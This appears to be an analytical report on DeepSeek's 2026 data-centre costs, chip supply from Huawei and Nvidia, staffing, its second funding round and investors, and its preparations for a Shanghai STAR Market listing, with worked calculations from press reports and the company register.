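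### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, has published estimates for two sites in the same region that run on Huawei chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) covers a campus in DeepSeek's chosen city, possibly used by ByteDance, with 221 megawatts of power for computing equipment and a capital cost of $8.4 billion. The other, in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), has 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion. Both work out at about $38 billion per gigawatt:

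8.4 ÷ 0.221 = 38.0 and 6.4 ÷ 0.170 = 37.6

Chinese brokers give a much lower figure of 160 to 170 billion yuan, according to 投中网. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gives a higher figure for sites with the most advanced chips. 香港中通社's *DeepSeek擬在內蒙古建大型AI數據中心* (2026) reports his figure as up to $50 billion, while 投中网 reports it as $50 billion to $60 billion.

DeepSeek's two rounds reportedly raised 51 billion and 105.5 billion yuan, a total of 156.5 billion ($23 billion). The last column shows how much of a gigawatt the total would pay for.

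| Estimate | Cost per gigawatt (billion dollars) | Cost per gigawatt (billion yuan) | Share the two rounds would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese brokers | 24–25 | 160–170 | 92–98% |
| Epoch AI | 38 | 257 | 61% |
| Jensen Huang | 50–60 | 338–405 | 39–46% |

Epoch AI's figure is the best guide for DeepSeek because it comes from actual sites in Inner Mongolia with Chinese chips, although it is based on satellite images and models of the equipment, not on financial accounts. It may be somewhat too high for DeepSeek because it covers only the power that reaches the computers, while DeepSeek's gigawatt may include cooling. If cooling and other overheads add 15%, a gigawatt from the grid leaves 870 megawatts for computing, and the cost falls to about $33 billion. However, the total for the two rounds includes the 20 billion yuan that Liang reportedly put into the first, an investment that the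 company register doesn't confirm.

So even if DeepSeek spent nothing on research or salaries, both rounds together would probably not buy a full gigawatt. It doesn't need all the money at once, since only part of the site has to be ready by early 2028, and it can add chips as it gets them. Leasing the buildings would save relatively little. The data-centre company GDS plans to invest more than 30 billion yuan over five years in Ulanqab, where it intends to build a gigawatt-class campus. If that sum covers the buildings, power supply and cooling but not the tenants' chips, it is only about an eighth of Epoch AI's total. DeepSeek would have to rent the chips as well to avoid most of the initial outlay.

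Cheap electricity is a smaller attraction than the press coverage suggests. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. That costs 3.1 billion yuan at the 0.358 yuan per kilowatt-hour that some Ulanqab data centres pay, and 5.3 to 6.1 billion at the 0.6 to 0.7 yuan that 投中网 gives for eastern China. The saving is 2 to 3 billion yuan a year, while equipment at Epoch AI's price costs about 51 billion yuan a year if it lasts five years.

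Speed probably matters more, because chips that wait for a power connection lose value without earning anything. The investment bank Morgan Stanley recommended Ulanqab for companies that need capacity quickly. The climate also lets operators cool their machines with outside air for about ten months of the year. Engineers can get there from Beijing by train in two hours, and data travels between the two cities in 2.1 milliseconds each way, a delay too short for a chatbot user to notice.

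### Nvidia for training, Huawei for answers

The chips are harder to get than the land or the power. The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia designed the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3, to stay within the first limits, but the US government banned its sale to China a year later. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek, startup chinesa de IA, monta datacenter bilionário de 1 GW* (2026) mentions accusations that DeepSeek evaded the US rules by using Nvidia chips banned in China.

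Huawei is the main Chinese alternative. Reuters' *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026) describes how ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba rushed to order Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in April because V4 could run on them. DeepSeek had made its own supply problem worse by showing much richer competitors that the chips were useful. In June, TrendForce (2026) reported that DeepSeek was expected to be among the first to use the next version, the 950DT.

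In early September Bloomberg, again citing unnamed people, reported that DeepSeek wanted at least 160,000 Huawei 950DT chips for the Inner Mongolia site, ten times the allocation Liang had mentioned in May. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) adds that these would fill only part of the site. By 10 September the reported price had risen above 250,000 yuan per chip. At that price the order would cost at least 40 billion yuan ($5.9 billion), more than a quarter of the money from both rounds. The actual price and delivery schedule are not public.

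It would be a very large order for Huawei to fill. Shortages of parts such as high-end memory would limit production of the 950DT to some hundreds of thousands of chips in 2026, according to Сизов (2026), *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*, a Ukrainian version of the Bloomberg report. Huawei has other customers to supply, and DeepSeek might wait more than a year for its full order. DeepSeek did not reply to Bloomberg, and Huawei had no immediate comment.

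Chip supply also affects what DeepSeek charges. According to the website index.vn, the company forecast that V4-Pro would become much cheaper in the second half of 2026, once Huawei delivered its Ascend 950 chips in volume. Instead, DeepSeek raised the price in August. It cut prices in September, but attributed the cut to a more efficient model.

Sources disagree about whether DeepSeek will train models on Huawei chips. According to Сизов, it has tried but still relies on Nvidia for training, and one person said it had no current plans to train on the 950DT, although Huawei designed the chip partly for that purpose. But The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that Liang told investors that training on Chinese chips was a major priority and that Huawei might start delivering training chips in the fourth quarter. He may have been describing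 a hope, or a small batch for trials. DeepSeek may also want to train on Huawei chips eventually but use the first large delivery to serve its customers.

Training is harder to move to new hardware because thousands of chips have to work on the same calculation for weeks, constantly exchanging results, and one faulty chip or connection can stop them all. Answering users takes a much smaller group of chips with its own copy of the model, and if that group fails, other groups take over its requests. Under the reported plan, DeepSeek would therefore use Huawei's chips to answer users, where faults do less damage, and save its scarce Nvidia chips for training. DeepSeek would still depend on American hardware for its next models.

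### DeepSeek's own chip

In July, China Money Network reported that DeepSeek was developing a chip for inference (running trained models) and was hiring more chip designers. DeepSeek has not announced a design, a manufacturer or a date, so this is the least certain of its hardware plans.

Chen (2026) writes in *Why Chinese AI labs like DeepSeek and Zhipu are looking beyond models* that a company can fit its own chip closely to the structure of its models, but has to spend heavily before it knows whether the design works. If the design cost 3 billion yuan and each chip were 50,000 yuan cheaper than an equivalent Huawei chip, DeepSeek would have to use 60,000 of them to break even. It has plans for at least 160,000 Huawei chips, so it could reach that number, but a change in the structure of its models might make its own chip obsolete first.

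Designing its own chip would not free DeepSeek from the shortage either. It would still need a factory to make the chip and a supply of fast memory, and US export controls prevent Chinese chipmakers from buying the most advanced production equipment. DeepSeek might end up competing with Huawei for the same production lines.

### Researchers and their options

DeepSeek is very small for its valuation. It had about 300 employees in early September, when it announced plans to hire 150 more. All the new jobs were for engineers, and none was in AI research, according to 金融界. Half of the recruitment drive focused on the systems that give each AI agent a temporary computer and shut it down afterwards. Cui Tianyi, who leads one of DeepSeek's engineering teams, said that everything from training jobs to user requests was growing at once, and that complexity was growing with it. In June DeepSeek had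 said it was trying to at least double the size of every department.

DeepSeek was also losing researchers. Luo Fuli, a core contributor to V3, went to Xiaomi for a reported salary of about 10 million yuan a year. Guo Daya, a core researcher on R1, joined ByteDance for a package of nearly 100 million yuan ($15 million), and Wang Bingxuan, a main author of DeepSeek's first language model, moved to Tencent. The pay figures are unconfirmed.

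DeepSeek could not match such offers for everyone in cash. Packages like Guo's for all 300 employees would cost about 30 billion yuan, nearly a fifth of both rounds. Options are cheaper for the company because they pay staff with a share of any future gain. If an employee used them today, paying the set price (the exercise price), the gain would be

gain = number of shares × (current share price − exercise price).

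Before the first round, DeepSeek's shares had no current price, so an employee with an offer from ByteDance had to weigh a known sum against equity of unknown value.

The funding rounds provided a price for DeepSeek's equity, which is needed to value its employees' options. DeepSeek has not published the terms of those options, but suppose an employee may buy 100 units of its registered capital at 10,000 yuan each. At the June valuation of 351 billion yuan, each unit was worth about 21,300 yuan, so the options had a paper gain of 1.13 million yuan. At the 500 billion yuan that investors discussed in August, a unit would be worth 30,400 yuan and the gain would be 2.04 million yuan. The gain rises by 80% when the unit price rises by 42%, because the exercise price stays the same. A fall in the unit price would also change the gain by a larger percentage, and below 10,000 yuan the options would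 not be worth exercising.

With only a reference price, the employee in the example could show a new employer what the options were worth, but could not necessarily sell any to pay for a flat. Some rivals could offer more. According to 金融界, Zhipu's shares listed in Hong Kong in January at HK$116.20 and at one point reached HK$2,980. The listing gave Zhipu's staff a public price and a prospect of selling. 鞭牛士, citing Reuters, reported that Liang wanted to use money from a DeepSeek listing to offer key researchers better share incentives. For them, the main benefit would be the chance to turn their options into cash once any lock-up had ended.

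## October and November 2026: how the second round closed

DeepSeek kept its second round open for two months after missing its end-of-August deadline. In that time it doubled the sum it wanted to raise. Judging by the company register, the new investors appear to have paid on the basis of the same 500 billion yuan valuation that Caijing had reported on 4 August.

### From 50 billion to 105.5 billion yuan

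*China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that DeepSeek increased its target twice, but accounts of the increases differ. According to 刘, the two increases took the target from 50 billion yuan to about 100 billion, and DeepSeek then raised slightly more. In the same reporter's English version for Yicai Global, the target rose to about 100 billion and "finally" to 105.5 billion. The English version is more plausible, because two increases ending at about 100 billion would require a target in between, and nobody has reported one.

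Press reports on 22 October disagreed on whether the round was over. The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepSeek had completed it at $15 billion, nearly double the initial target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). The Information also called it complete. But Shanghai Securities News reported that day that DeepSeek still planned to expand the round and might finalise it within days, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) also did not call the round complete.

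The cautious version was probably closer to the truth. The new investors hold their shares through a second holding partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, which dates from 21 August. According to *梁文锋股权被稀释！* (2026), an article on the register by the Sichuan news outlet 川观新闻, the partnership took in their capital only at the end of October. On 22 October most of the investors had presumably committed to the round but had not yet become partners.

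On 30 October, The Information published a more exact figure of 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors. The earlier figure of $15 billion was about 100 billion yuan at the exchange rate in 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026). The extra 5 billion yuan or so could be money that came in later, or the first report may have rounded its figure.

DeepSeek's entry in the company register changed on 17 November, and the Chinese press reported the change two days later. DeepSeek still had not confirmed how much it had raised, so 东方财富网's *31家出资主体现身，DeepSeek第二轮融资落地，或创国内AI行业最高纪录* (2026) gives a range of 100 to 105.5 billion yuan, citing other media and their unnamed sources. Any amount in that range would make the round the largest venture financing a Chinese AI company has ever received.

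### Why DeepSeek took twice as much

Two people familiar with the round told The Information that the rising price of Nvidia chips was one reason for the larger target. 智东西 reported that over the four months of the round, the price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times what similar servers cost in most other countries. US export restrictions and a worldwide memory shortage had made such machines scarce in China.

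That is a rise of 27%, so DeepSeek needed about 63 billion yuan in the autumn to buy as many servers as 50 billion would have bought in July. Chip prices explain only about a quarter of the increase in the target, unless DeepSeek expected prices to keep rising.

DeepSeek was also preparing for the possibility that the AI boom would end. Shares in two listed Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu, had fallen sharply, partly because early investors sold once their lock-ups expired. If investors lost interest in AI, DeepSeek might find it hard to raise money at this price, or on terms that gave shareholders so little say, so it had good reason to raise more than it could spend at once.

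刘 and Yicai Global instead emphasise demand from investors, which exceeded what DeepSeek had planned to sell. The two explanations are compatible, since strong demand made a larger round possible and the other concerns made it attractive. DeepSeek could have tried to raise the price, but it chose to sell more shares. As a result, existing shareholders gave up 17.4% of the company, instead of the 9.1% they would have given up on the August terms. To raise 105.5 billion yuan for only 9.1%, DeepSeek would have needed a pre-money valuation of more than a trillion yuan, and it is far from clear that investors would have paid that.

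### Who invested

Thirty-one investing entities joined the partnership. Some belong together, such as three funds connected to CATL, so the number fits The Information's "nearly 30" investors. Tencent and the CATL funds are the largest, with 9.5653% of the partnership each, and both reportedly paid 10 billion yuan. If 9.5653% cost 10 billion, the whole partnership cost

10 ÷ 0.095653 = 104.5 billion yuan.

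Each payment in the table is this total multiplied by the investor's share, as listed by 科创板日报. The press has reported only some of these amounts.

| Industry | Investors and calculated payments (billion yuan) | Total (billion yuan) | Share of the partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | Tencent 10.0, Meituan 3.0, NetEase 2.5, Trip.com 1.5, Xiaohongshu 1.0 | 18.0 | 17.2% |
| Batteries | CATL funds 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.6% |
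| Telecoms | China Mobile 8.0, China Telecom 3.0 | 11.0 | 10.5% |
| Phones, appliances, electronics and cars | vivo 3.0, Midea 3.0, Luxshare 2.9, Geely 1.0 | 9.9 | 9.5% |
| Chips | Stony Creek Capital 3.5, a fund linked to SMIC 1.7, GigaDevice 1.5 | 6.7 | 6.4% |
| Securities and insurance | CITIC Securities 8.0, a fund linked to China Life 5.0, CICC 2.0 | 15.0 | 14.3% |
| Investment firms | Monolith 7.5; CPE, Boyu, Shixiang and Zhengxingu 3.5 each; IDG 3.5; Gaorong and Legend 3.0 each; Hengdian and Hongzhuo 1.5 each | 34.0 | 32.5% |

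Tencent invested the same amount as in June but got fewer shares, because the price per share had risen 42%. Its June stake has been diluted to about 2.4% of DeepSeek and the new investment adds 1.65%, so Tencent is now the largest outside investor, with about 4%. Monolith increased its investment from about 3 billion yuan to 7.5 billion, and the CATL group doubled its own. JD.com, which reportedly invested 3 billion yuan in June, is not on the list of investors in the second round.

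The list includes all the prospective newcomers that the press named in August except the state investors from Hefei, who may have invested through one of the funds. It also omits the memory-chip maker CXMT and its chairman, Zhu Yiming, although The Information named both as investors. Zhu founded GigaDevice, which is on the list and has ties to Stony Creek's fund, so he and CXMT may have invested that way. DeepSeek reportedly bought shares in CXMT's listing during the summer. If both reports are right, each company owns a small stake in the other.

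Far more than 31 companies have money in DeepSeek, because many of the partners are themselves funds. Monolith's fund alone has 13 listed companies among its investors, including the video site Bilibili, the question-and-answer site Zhihu, the gold and copper producer Zijin Mining, the chip designer MetaX, and the ice cream and bubble tea chain Mixue.

### How DeepSeek chose its investors

DeepSeek could choose its investors and, according to 科创板日报, wanted industrial companies whose business fitted with its own. Even some of the industrial companies it accepted could not join the partnership directly and had to invest through a fund run by an investment firm.

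As in the first round, DeepSeek checked the investors behind the funds. Several fund managers had courted one backer, but DeepSeek turned it down after seeing its name on a list, and it ended up without a stake. When other investors asked for better terms through their fund managers, the answer was nearly always that there was no room to negotiate, a person familiar with the deal told 科创板日报. They also received little information about DeepSeek.

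Some would-be investors gave up for financial reasons. One decided to wait after subtracting taxes and other costs from its expected return. Costs can greatly reduce the return for those who invest through a fund. Suppose a fund takes 10% of an investor's money in fees over five years and then a fifth of the profit. If DeepSeek's value doubles in that time, 100 yuan invested directly becomes 200, a return of about 15% a year. Through the fund, only 90 yuan goes into DeepSeek and grows to 180. The manager takes 16 of the 80 yuan gain, leaving the investor with 164, a return of about 10% a year. Another layer of funds would reduce the return further.

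科创板日报 reports that most industrial investors were more interested in working with DeepSeek than in the return, and that some of the internet companies plan to do business with it. Vivo, for example, needs models for its phones, and Meituan could use them in its delivery and shopping services. This interest may explain why industrial investors accepted terms that a purely financial investor might have refused. Many investors also cited support for Chinese AI as a reason, though they had little to lose by saying so.

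The lock-up may be less strict than it seemed in June. The Information reported in October that first-round investors had promised to hold their shares for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner. Earlier reports did not mention that exception. It is unclear whether second-round investors made the same promise. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, confirms only that they also have no vote.

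### What the register shows about the price

In the November entry, DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16,447,496 yuan to 19,918,707 yuan. The partnership subscribed for 3,438,974 yuan of the increase, which gives it 17.265% of the company. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, the state fund that had bought shares directly in June, subscribed for the remaining 32,237 yuan.

Whatever investors pay above this nominal capital goes into the company's reserves, which the public register does not record. Tencent's investment has three different values as a result:

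- 10 billion yuan, the reported payment
- 328.9 million yuan, its contribution in the partnership's register entry, according to TMTPost
- 328,949 yuan, its portion of DeepSeek's registered capital

The partnership's recorded capital of 3.44 billion yuan is likewise nominal. It equals exactly 1,000 yuan for each yuan of DeepSeek's registered capital that the partnership holds, plus 5,000 yuan from Liang's company, the general partner. Liang controls all of the partnership's votes through that 5,000 yuan stake.

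What the register does provide is proportions, and one reported payment is enough to turn them into prices. If Tencent paid 10 billion yuan for its part of the new capital, the old capital was worth

10 billion × 16,447,496 ÷ 328,949 = 500.0 billion yuan,

which is the pre-money valuation from August. At the price Tencent paid, all the new capital cost 105.5 billion, of which 104.5 billion came through the partnership. The remaining 0.98 billion came from the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which had paid about the same amount in June.

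The table compares the press figures with the results of this calculation, all in billions of yuan. The IDG figure in the middle column is the 6.5 billion IDG reportedly invested over both rounds, minus about 3 billion for the first.

| | Press | Calculated from the register and Tencent's 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| CATL group | 10 | 10.0 |
| Monolith | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Boyu | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| IDG | about 3.5 | 3.47 |
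| National AI Industry Investment Fund | about 1 | 0.98 |
| Total raised | 105.5 | 105.5 |
| Pre-money valuation | 500 (August) | 500.0 |
| Post-money valuation | 615.5 | 605.5 |

Every figure agrees except the last. This does not prove that the investors paid these sums, because the calculation starts from a press figure, and the proportions in the register would be the same if everyone had paid half as much. But The Information published most of the payments before the new register entry appeared, and Caijing had the valuation nearly three months earlier from its own sources. Such a close match would be a strange coincidence if those reports were wrong. Nearly all the calculated payments are also round numbers, such as 8.0, 5.0 and 3.0 billion, as expected if investors had agreed to pay round sums.

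### The reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan

The post-money valuation in most press reports is 615.5 billion yuan, which Yicai Global converts to $91.7 billion. That is 10 billion too high for the other numbers. New investors hold 17.43% of DeepSeek, and 17.43% of 615.5 billion is 107.3 billion, which is more than anyone has reported. If they paid 105.5 billion, the company was worth

105.5 ÷ 0.1743 = about 605.5 billion yuan,

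or about $90 billion.

The most likely explanation is a reporting error, since the two figures differ by a single digit. Alternatively, the higher figure may include 10 billion yuan that does not appear in the register. Something similar seems to have happened in June, when Liang's reported 20 billion bought no new shares, but nobody has reported a contribution from him this time. The discrepancy is only 1.6%, too small to affect a judgement of whether DeepSeek is worth the price.

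The register leaves no doubt about dilution. Every earlier shareholder except the state fund lost about a sixth of its percentage stake.

| Shareholder | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, controlled by Liang | 60.19% | 49.70% |
| Liang Wenfeng directly | 31.01% | 25.60% |
| Hangzhou Chengyan, second-round partnership | none | 17.27% |
| Hangzhou Chengli, first-round partnership | 8.52% | 7.04% |
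| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.28% | 0.39% |

Outside investors now have a claim on 24.7% of DeepSeek's value. Liang controls all the votes except those attached to the state fund's stake, so his share fell only from 99.72% to 99.61%.

### State money

State investors supplied about 27% of the second round, up from 2% of the first, according to The Information. Their share of both rounds combined is about 19%. TMTPost attributes 27% of the second round to the state, 26.5% to venture capital and 41.9% to technology companies, but the last two figures seem to cover both rounds. 智东西 also reports about 42% for technology companies across both rounds. Adding the state's 19% to TMTPost's figures for venture capital and technology companies gives 87.4%, and Liang's reported 20 billion yuan accounts for almost exactly the rest.

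The Information probably counted the fund linked to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, as a state investor to reach its 27% figure. On the partnership list, China Mobile, China Telecom, CITIC Securities, CICC, the China Life fund and the National AI Industry Investment Fund account for 27 billion yuan, or 25.6% of the round. Adding the SMIC-linked fund brings the total to 28.6 billion yuan, or 27.2%.

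The 2% for June counts only the National AI Industry Investment Fund, as a share of a total that includes Liang's money. Adding the five state-backed partners in Monolith's first-round fund, and counting only outside money in the total, gives about 5%. Other funds in the second round may also contain state money that the 27% leaves out. The increase is large on any of these counts.

One reading is that the state is gaining influence over China's best-known AI company. The identity of the investors supports this more than the size of their stakes. China Mobile and China Telecom run data centres and sell cloud services, SMIC makes chips, and CITIC Securities is reportedly preparing DeepSeek's listing. Each controls something DeepSeek needs and could help or hinder it without using its shareholder votes. DeepSeek also now has a reason to stay on good terms with them that it lacked when High-Flyer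 paid for everything.

The terms of the investment suggest the opposite. State-linked investors put up 27% of the money in this round, but even with the June purchase they hold only about 5% of the company. Only one of them can vote, and it has 0.39% of the vote. DeepSeek apparently gave them no better terms than anyone else, and at least one state investor stayed out because it could not accept the partnership structure. More than half of the state-linked money came from two securities firms and an insurer, whose business includes investing and which would have wanted to join the year's most sought-after deal whatever the government thought.

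Ordinary investment explains most of what is known about this money. The Chinese government had plenty of power over DeepSeek before it owned shares, through regulation and the approval that any listing in Shanghai requires. A shareholding adds little to that unless it comes with special rights. A state-backed investor got such rights at ByteDance in 2021, when it took 1% of a key Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board. The National AI Industry Investment Fund has a smaller percentage of DeepSeek, and none of the reported terms gives it a board seat or a veto.

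## July to December 2026: preparations for a Shanghai listing

DeepSeek was already preparing to sell shares to the public when it opened its second round in July. By early December it had a securities firm and a finance chief working on the listing but had made no public filing.

Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on 14 July that DeepSeek was preparing to list in mainland China. TechNode's *DeepSeek may file mainland IPO application this year* (2026) relays from the report that DeepSeek was talking to accountants and banks, wanted its shares to start trading in 2027, and might still change its timetable. 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news service, adds from the same report that the accountants were to finish the accounts by the end of December and that DeepSeek would apply at the end of the year or early in 2027.

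On 9 September, Reuters reported that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities, one of China's largest securities firms, to prepare a listing on the STAR Market. The newspaper 21st Century Business Herald confirmed the story with its own source that day. According to 金融界, this source said that CITIC had begun due diligence, the check of a company's accounts, contracts and ownership, but that the two sides had not yet signed an agreement for listing tutoring, the supervised preparation required before an application. DeepSeek hadn't decided how much to raise, when, or at what price. 郑 reports that a source also confirmed CITIC's role to 每日经济新闻. All three outlets relied on unnamed people, possibly the same ones.

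On 15 September Reuters reported that DeepSeek planned to hire Yan Wentao as its first chief financial officer, citing two people with knowledge of the plan (AsiaOne, *China's DeepSeek hires dealmaker as CFO ahead of possible IPO*, 2026). Yan, born in 1991, was a partner at GL Ventures, the venture capital arm of the investment firm Hillhouse, and had invested in DeepSeek's rival MiniMax. Hillhouse has no stake in DeepSeek. Yan took up the post in late September, according to 第一财经. DeepSeek could do without a finance chief while its founder's hedge fund was financing it, but a listed company needs someone to answer for its accounts and speak to investors. Yan's background is in deals, so others will probably handle the slower work on accounts and controls.

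Preparations were continuing in November. 科创板日报 reported that DeepSeek planned to start the listing process before the end of the year, while 第一财经 mentioned market talk of a prospectus by the end of 2026. As of 5 December there was no news of a tutoring registration or an application. DeepSeek had not publicly confirmed or denied the plan.

### The steps to a listing

DeepSeek must become a joint-stock company before it can list. DoNews' *DeepSeek增资至约1992万*, a summary of the November register entry, still refers to it by a limited liability company's name. The issuer must also have operated for at least three years. If DeepSeek converts on the basis of its existing book value, the three years count from its founding in July 2023, so it met the requirement in July 2026, the month Bloomberg reported its plans.

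The table sets out the usual route, with Unitree as the example.

| Step | What happens | Usual time | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | The company becomes a joint-stock company | One to three months | May 2025 |
| Tutoring | A securities firm trains managers and main shareholders and corrects weaknesses, under the local securities regulator | At least three months | July to November 2025 |
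| Application | The exchange checks that the papers are complete | Five working days | Accepted 20 March 2026 |
| Review and registration | The exchange questions the company and votes, then the national regulator decides | Up to three months, plus up to three for the company's answers | Registered 2 July 2026 |
| Pricing and sale | Institutions bid, the company sets a price and trading starts | A few weeks, and at most a year after registration | 31 July to 19 August 2026 |

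Unitree's registration came 104 days after its application was accepted, and trading began 48 days later. The period from the start of tutoring to the application was longer, about eight months.

Tutoring takes at least three months, so 21st Century Business Herald calculated that DeepSeek would have to register in September to apply by the end of the year. The paper searched the website of the securities regulator for Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, and found no record of the company. Unless DeepSeek registered without anyone noticing, it can no longer apply in 2026. It could still keep to the looser plan reported by 科创板日报, since registering for tutoring would count as starting the process.

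DeepSeek could still list in 2027. If it registers on 15 December, finishes tutoring in three months, applies at once and then moves at Unitree's pace, its shares would start trading in mid-August 2027. If it took eight months to get from tutoring to an accepted application, as Unitree did, trading would start in early 2028. DeepSeek has more complicated ownership than Unitree and has never published accounts, so the slower timetable is at least as likely unless the authorities speed up the process.

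Since June 2025, the Shanghai Stock Exchange has been able to review some technology companies' listing documents privately before they formally apply, which shortens the public stage. DeepSeek could therefore at some point be further along than the public record shows, although regulators do publish registrations for pre-listing tutoring on their websites.

### Which listing standard DeepSeek could use

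A STAR Market applicant has to meet one of five standards, each combining a minimum expected market value with a different financial or technical test. Investors valued DeepSeek at 500 billion yuan in the second round, far above all the minimums, so only the financial and technical tests matter.

21st Century Business Herald relays a press report that DeepSeek's revenue for the first seven months of 2026 was about 475 million yuan, roughly ten times its total for 2025, which would put 2025 revenue below 50 million yuan. The newspaper warns that the figure does not come from company accounts, but it is the best available. The last two columns use these figures.

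| Standard | Minimum value (billion yuan) | Main test | On 2025 accounts | On 2026 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | Two years of profit totalling 50 million yuan, or one profitable year with revenue of 100 million | Very unlikely | Profit unknown |
| Second | 1.5 | Revenue of 200 million yuan, with research spending at 15% of revenue over three years | No | Almost certainly |
| Third | 2 | Revenue of 300 million yuan and operating cash flow of 100 million over three years | No | Cash flow unknown |
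| Fourth | 3 | Revenue of 300 million yuan | No | Yes |
| Fifth | 4 | No revenue or profit needed, but a clear technical lead | Probably | Probably |

The revenue tests use the last complete financial year. Accounts ready by the end of December cannot cover all of 2026, so an application based on them would depend on the fifth standard. If DeepSeek waits a few months for its full-year accounts, it can choose between the revenue tests and the fifth standard. A banker told 21st Century Business Herald that DeepSeek might prefer to support its valuation with a full year of accounts, because annualised revenue would carry less weight in a prospectus. That would be another reason to expect an application in 2027.

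The fifth standard was long used mainly by drug developers with no products on sale. On 17 June, two days after the reported close of DeepSeek's first round, Wu Qing, the chairman of China's securities regulator, announced that the standard would extend to AI. The Shanghai Stock Exchange then issued a guideline on how model developers could use it, which it announced in English in *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set* (2026). The guideline took effect on the day of issue, according to LexisCN's *SSE Issues the Fifth Listing Standard of the STAR Market* (2026). The minimum expected value is 4 billion yuan, or $591 million, according to Shen's South China Morning Post report, *Shanghai charts IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*.

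The new rules suit DeepSeek well. An applicant must have released at least one large model in wide use and must show a lead over others in its field. 钛媒体's July commentary, *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*, calls the rules practically made to measure for DeepSeek, but the explanatory note by the exchange (上海证券交易所) traces the change to a June 2025 policy that also covers commercial space flight and low-altitude aviation. In the note, the exchange argues that model developers must spend heavily for a long time on research, computing and specialists before they have much revenue. That description fits several Chinese companies, and DeepSeek may soon have enough revenue not to need the exception.

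### What a prospectus would reveal

DeepSeek would have to publish audited accounts for three years, with its revenue by product, profit or loss, and research spending. A prospectus also covers the largest customers and suppliers and any dealings with related parties. DeepSeek's related parties include High-Flyer and Tencent, which is both a shareholder and a distributor of its models.

The AI guideline asks for more. In its fourth article, 上海证券交易所 requires a company using the fifth standard to support its claim to a technical lead with evidence such as:

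- the size and complexity of its models, and how robust and safe they are
- their rankings over the past year in leading Chinese and foreign tests
- how well it obtains and manages data
- its ability to keep improving its models

钛媒体 reports that the guideline also requires figures for users, model calls and downloads. DeepSeek can provide most of this easily, since it publishes its models and other people test them. The guideline's part on data is harder to satisfy, because the exchange could ask DeepSeek to respond to Anthropic's accusation that it trained on Claude's answers.

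Suppliers are probably the most delicate subject. A prospectus normally shows what equipment a company owns and where it bought it, and much of DeepSeek's equipment is Nvidia chips. Chinese rules let a company omit state secrets and some commercial secrets if it can justify doing so. DeepSeek would very likely ask for such an exemption, and the exchange has little reason to insist on details that would help American investigators.

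A prospectus would also settle several disputes about the funding rounds. If an investor bought shares within a year before the application, the company has to disclose the price, how the two sides set it and why the investor bought the shares. DeepSeek would have to disclose what Liang received for his reported 20 billion yuan in June and whether the second round valued the company at 605.5 or 615.5 billion yuan.

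### The holding partnerships and Liang's control

钛媒体 argues that Liang's control is the obvious difficulty. In a private company he could settle questions about the holding partnerships directly with his investors, but the exchange will want to know who counts as a shareholder, how partnership stakes convert into shares in the listed company, and when their owners can sell. It concludes that Liang will have to give up some control.

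The arithmetic doesn't support that conclusion. Liang controls 99.61% of the votes. If DeepSeek sold new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company, as Unitree did, he would still have 89.6%. Suppose the exchange then objected to the two partnerships that hold the outside investors' shares, and DeepSeek replaced them with shares that their owners could vote. Liang would keep his direct stake and that of Ningbo Cheng'en, the older partnership he controls. Together these are 75.3% of DeepSeek now and would be

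75.3% × 0.9 = 67.8%

after the listing. That is still more than the two thirds needed to change the company's articles.

Liang could also use shares with extra votes, as Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, does to control his company. The STAR Market allows founders up to ten votes per share if the company expects a market value of at least 10 billion yuan, provided that ordinary shares keep at least a tenth of all votes. Liang could therefore hold at most 90% of the votes, almost exactly what the partnerships would leave him after a sale of 10%. His shares would carry only one vote each on a few matters, such as changes to the articles and the choice of auditors and independent directors.

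The rules also allow shareholders that are partnerships in which the general partner does the voting, and many listed Chinese companies have them. The rules require that no one secretly holds shares for somebody else and that the company can trace its owners. The exchange would count the investors behind the partnerships, because a company with more than 200 shareholders faces additional checks. The two partnerships have about 40 investors between them, and a properly registered fund usually counts as one. DeepSeek may have had a listing in mind when it insisted on checking the backers of every fund, and those checks will help meet these requirements.

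The partnerships could cause more trouble for the investors than for Liang. Shareholders who bought within a year before an application must normally keep their shares for three years from the purchase, which for the second round means until November 2029. A controlling shareholder must wait three years from the listing, and the exchange usually expects the same of partnerships the controller runs. If DeepSeek listed in August 2027, that wait would end in August 2030. First-round investors reportedly agreed to hold for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner, so a listing might free them less than a year early. DeepSeek could avoid this by moving the investors' shares out of partnerships that Liang controls, but the investors would then get votes.

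### CITIC as sponsor and shareholder

CITIC Securities would act as sponsor, which means vouching for the accuracy of DeepSeek's application. It also owns part of the company. Its subsidiary CITIC Securities Investment holds 7.6522% of Hangzhou Chengyan, the second-round partnership, which in turn holds 17.265% of DeepSeek:

0.076522 × 0.17265 = 0.0132, or about 1.3%.

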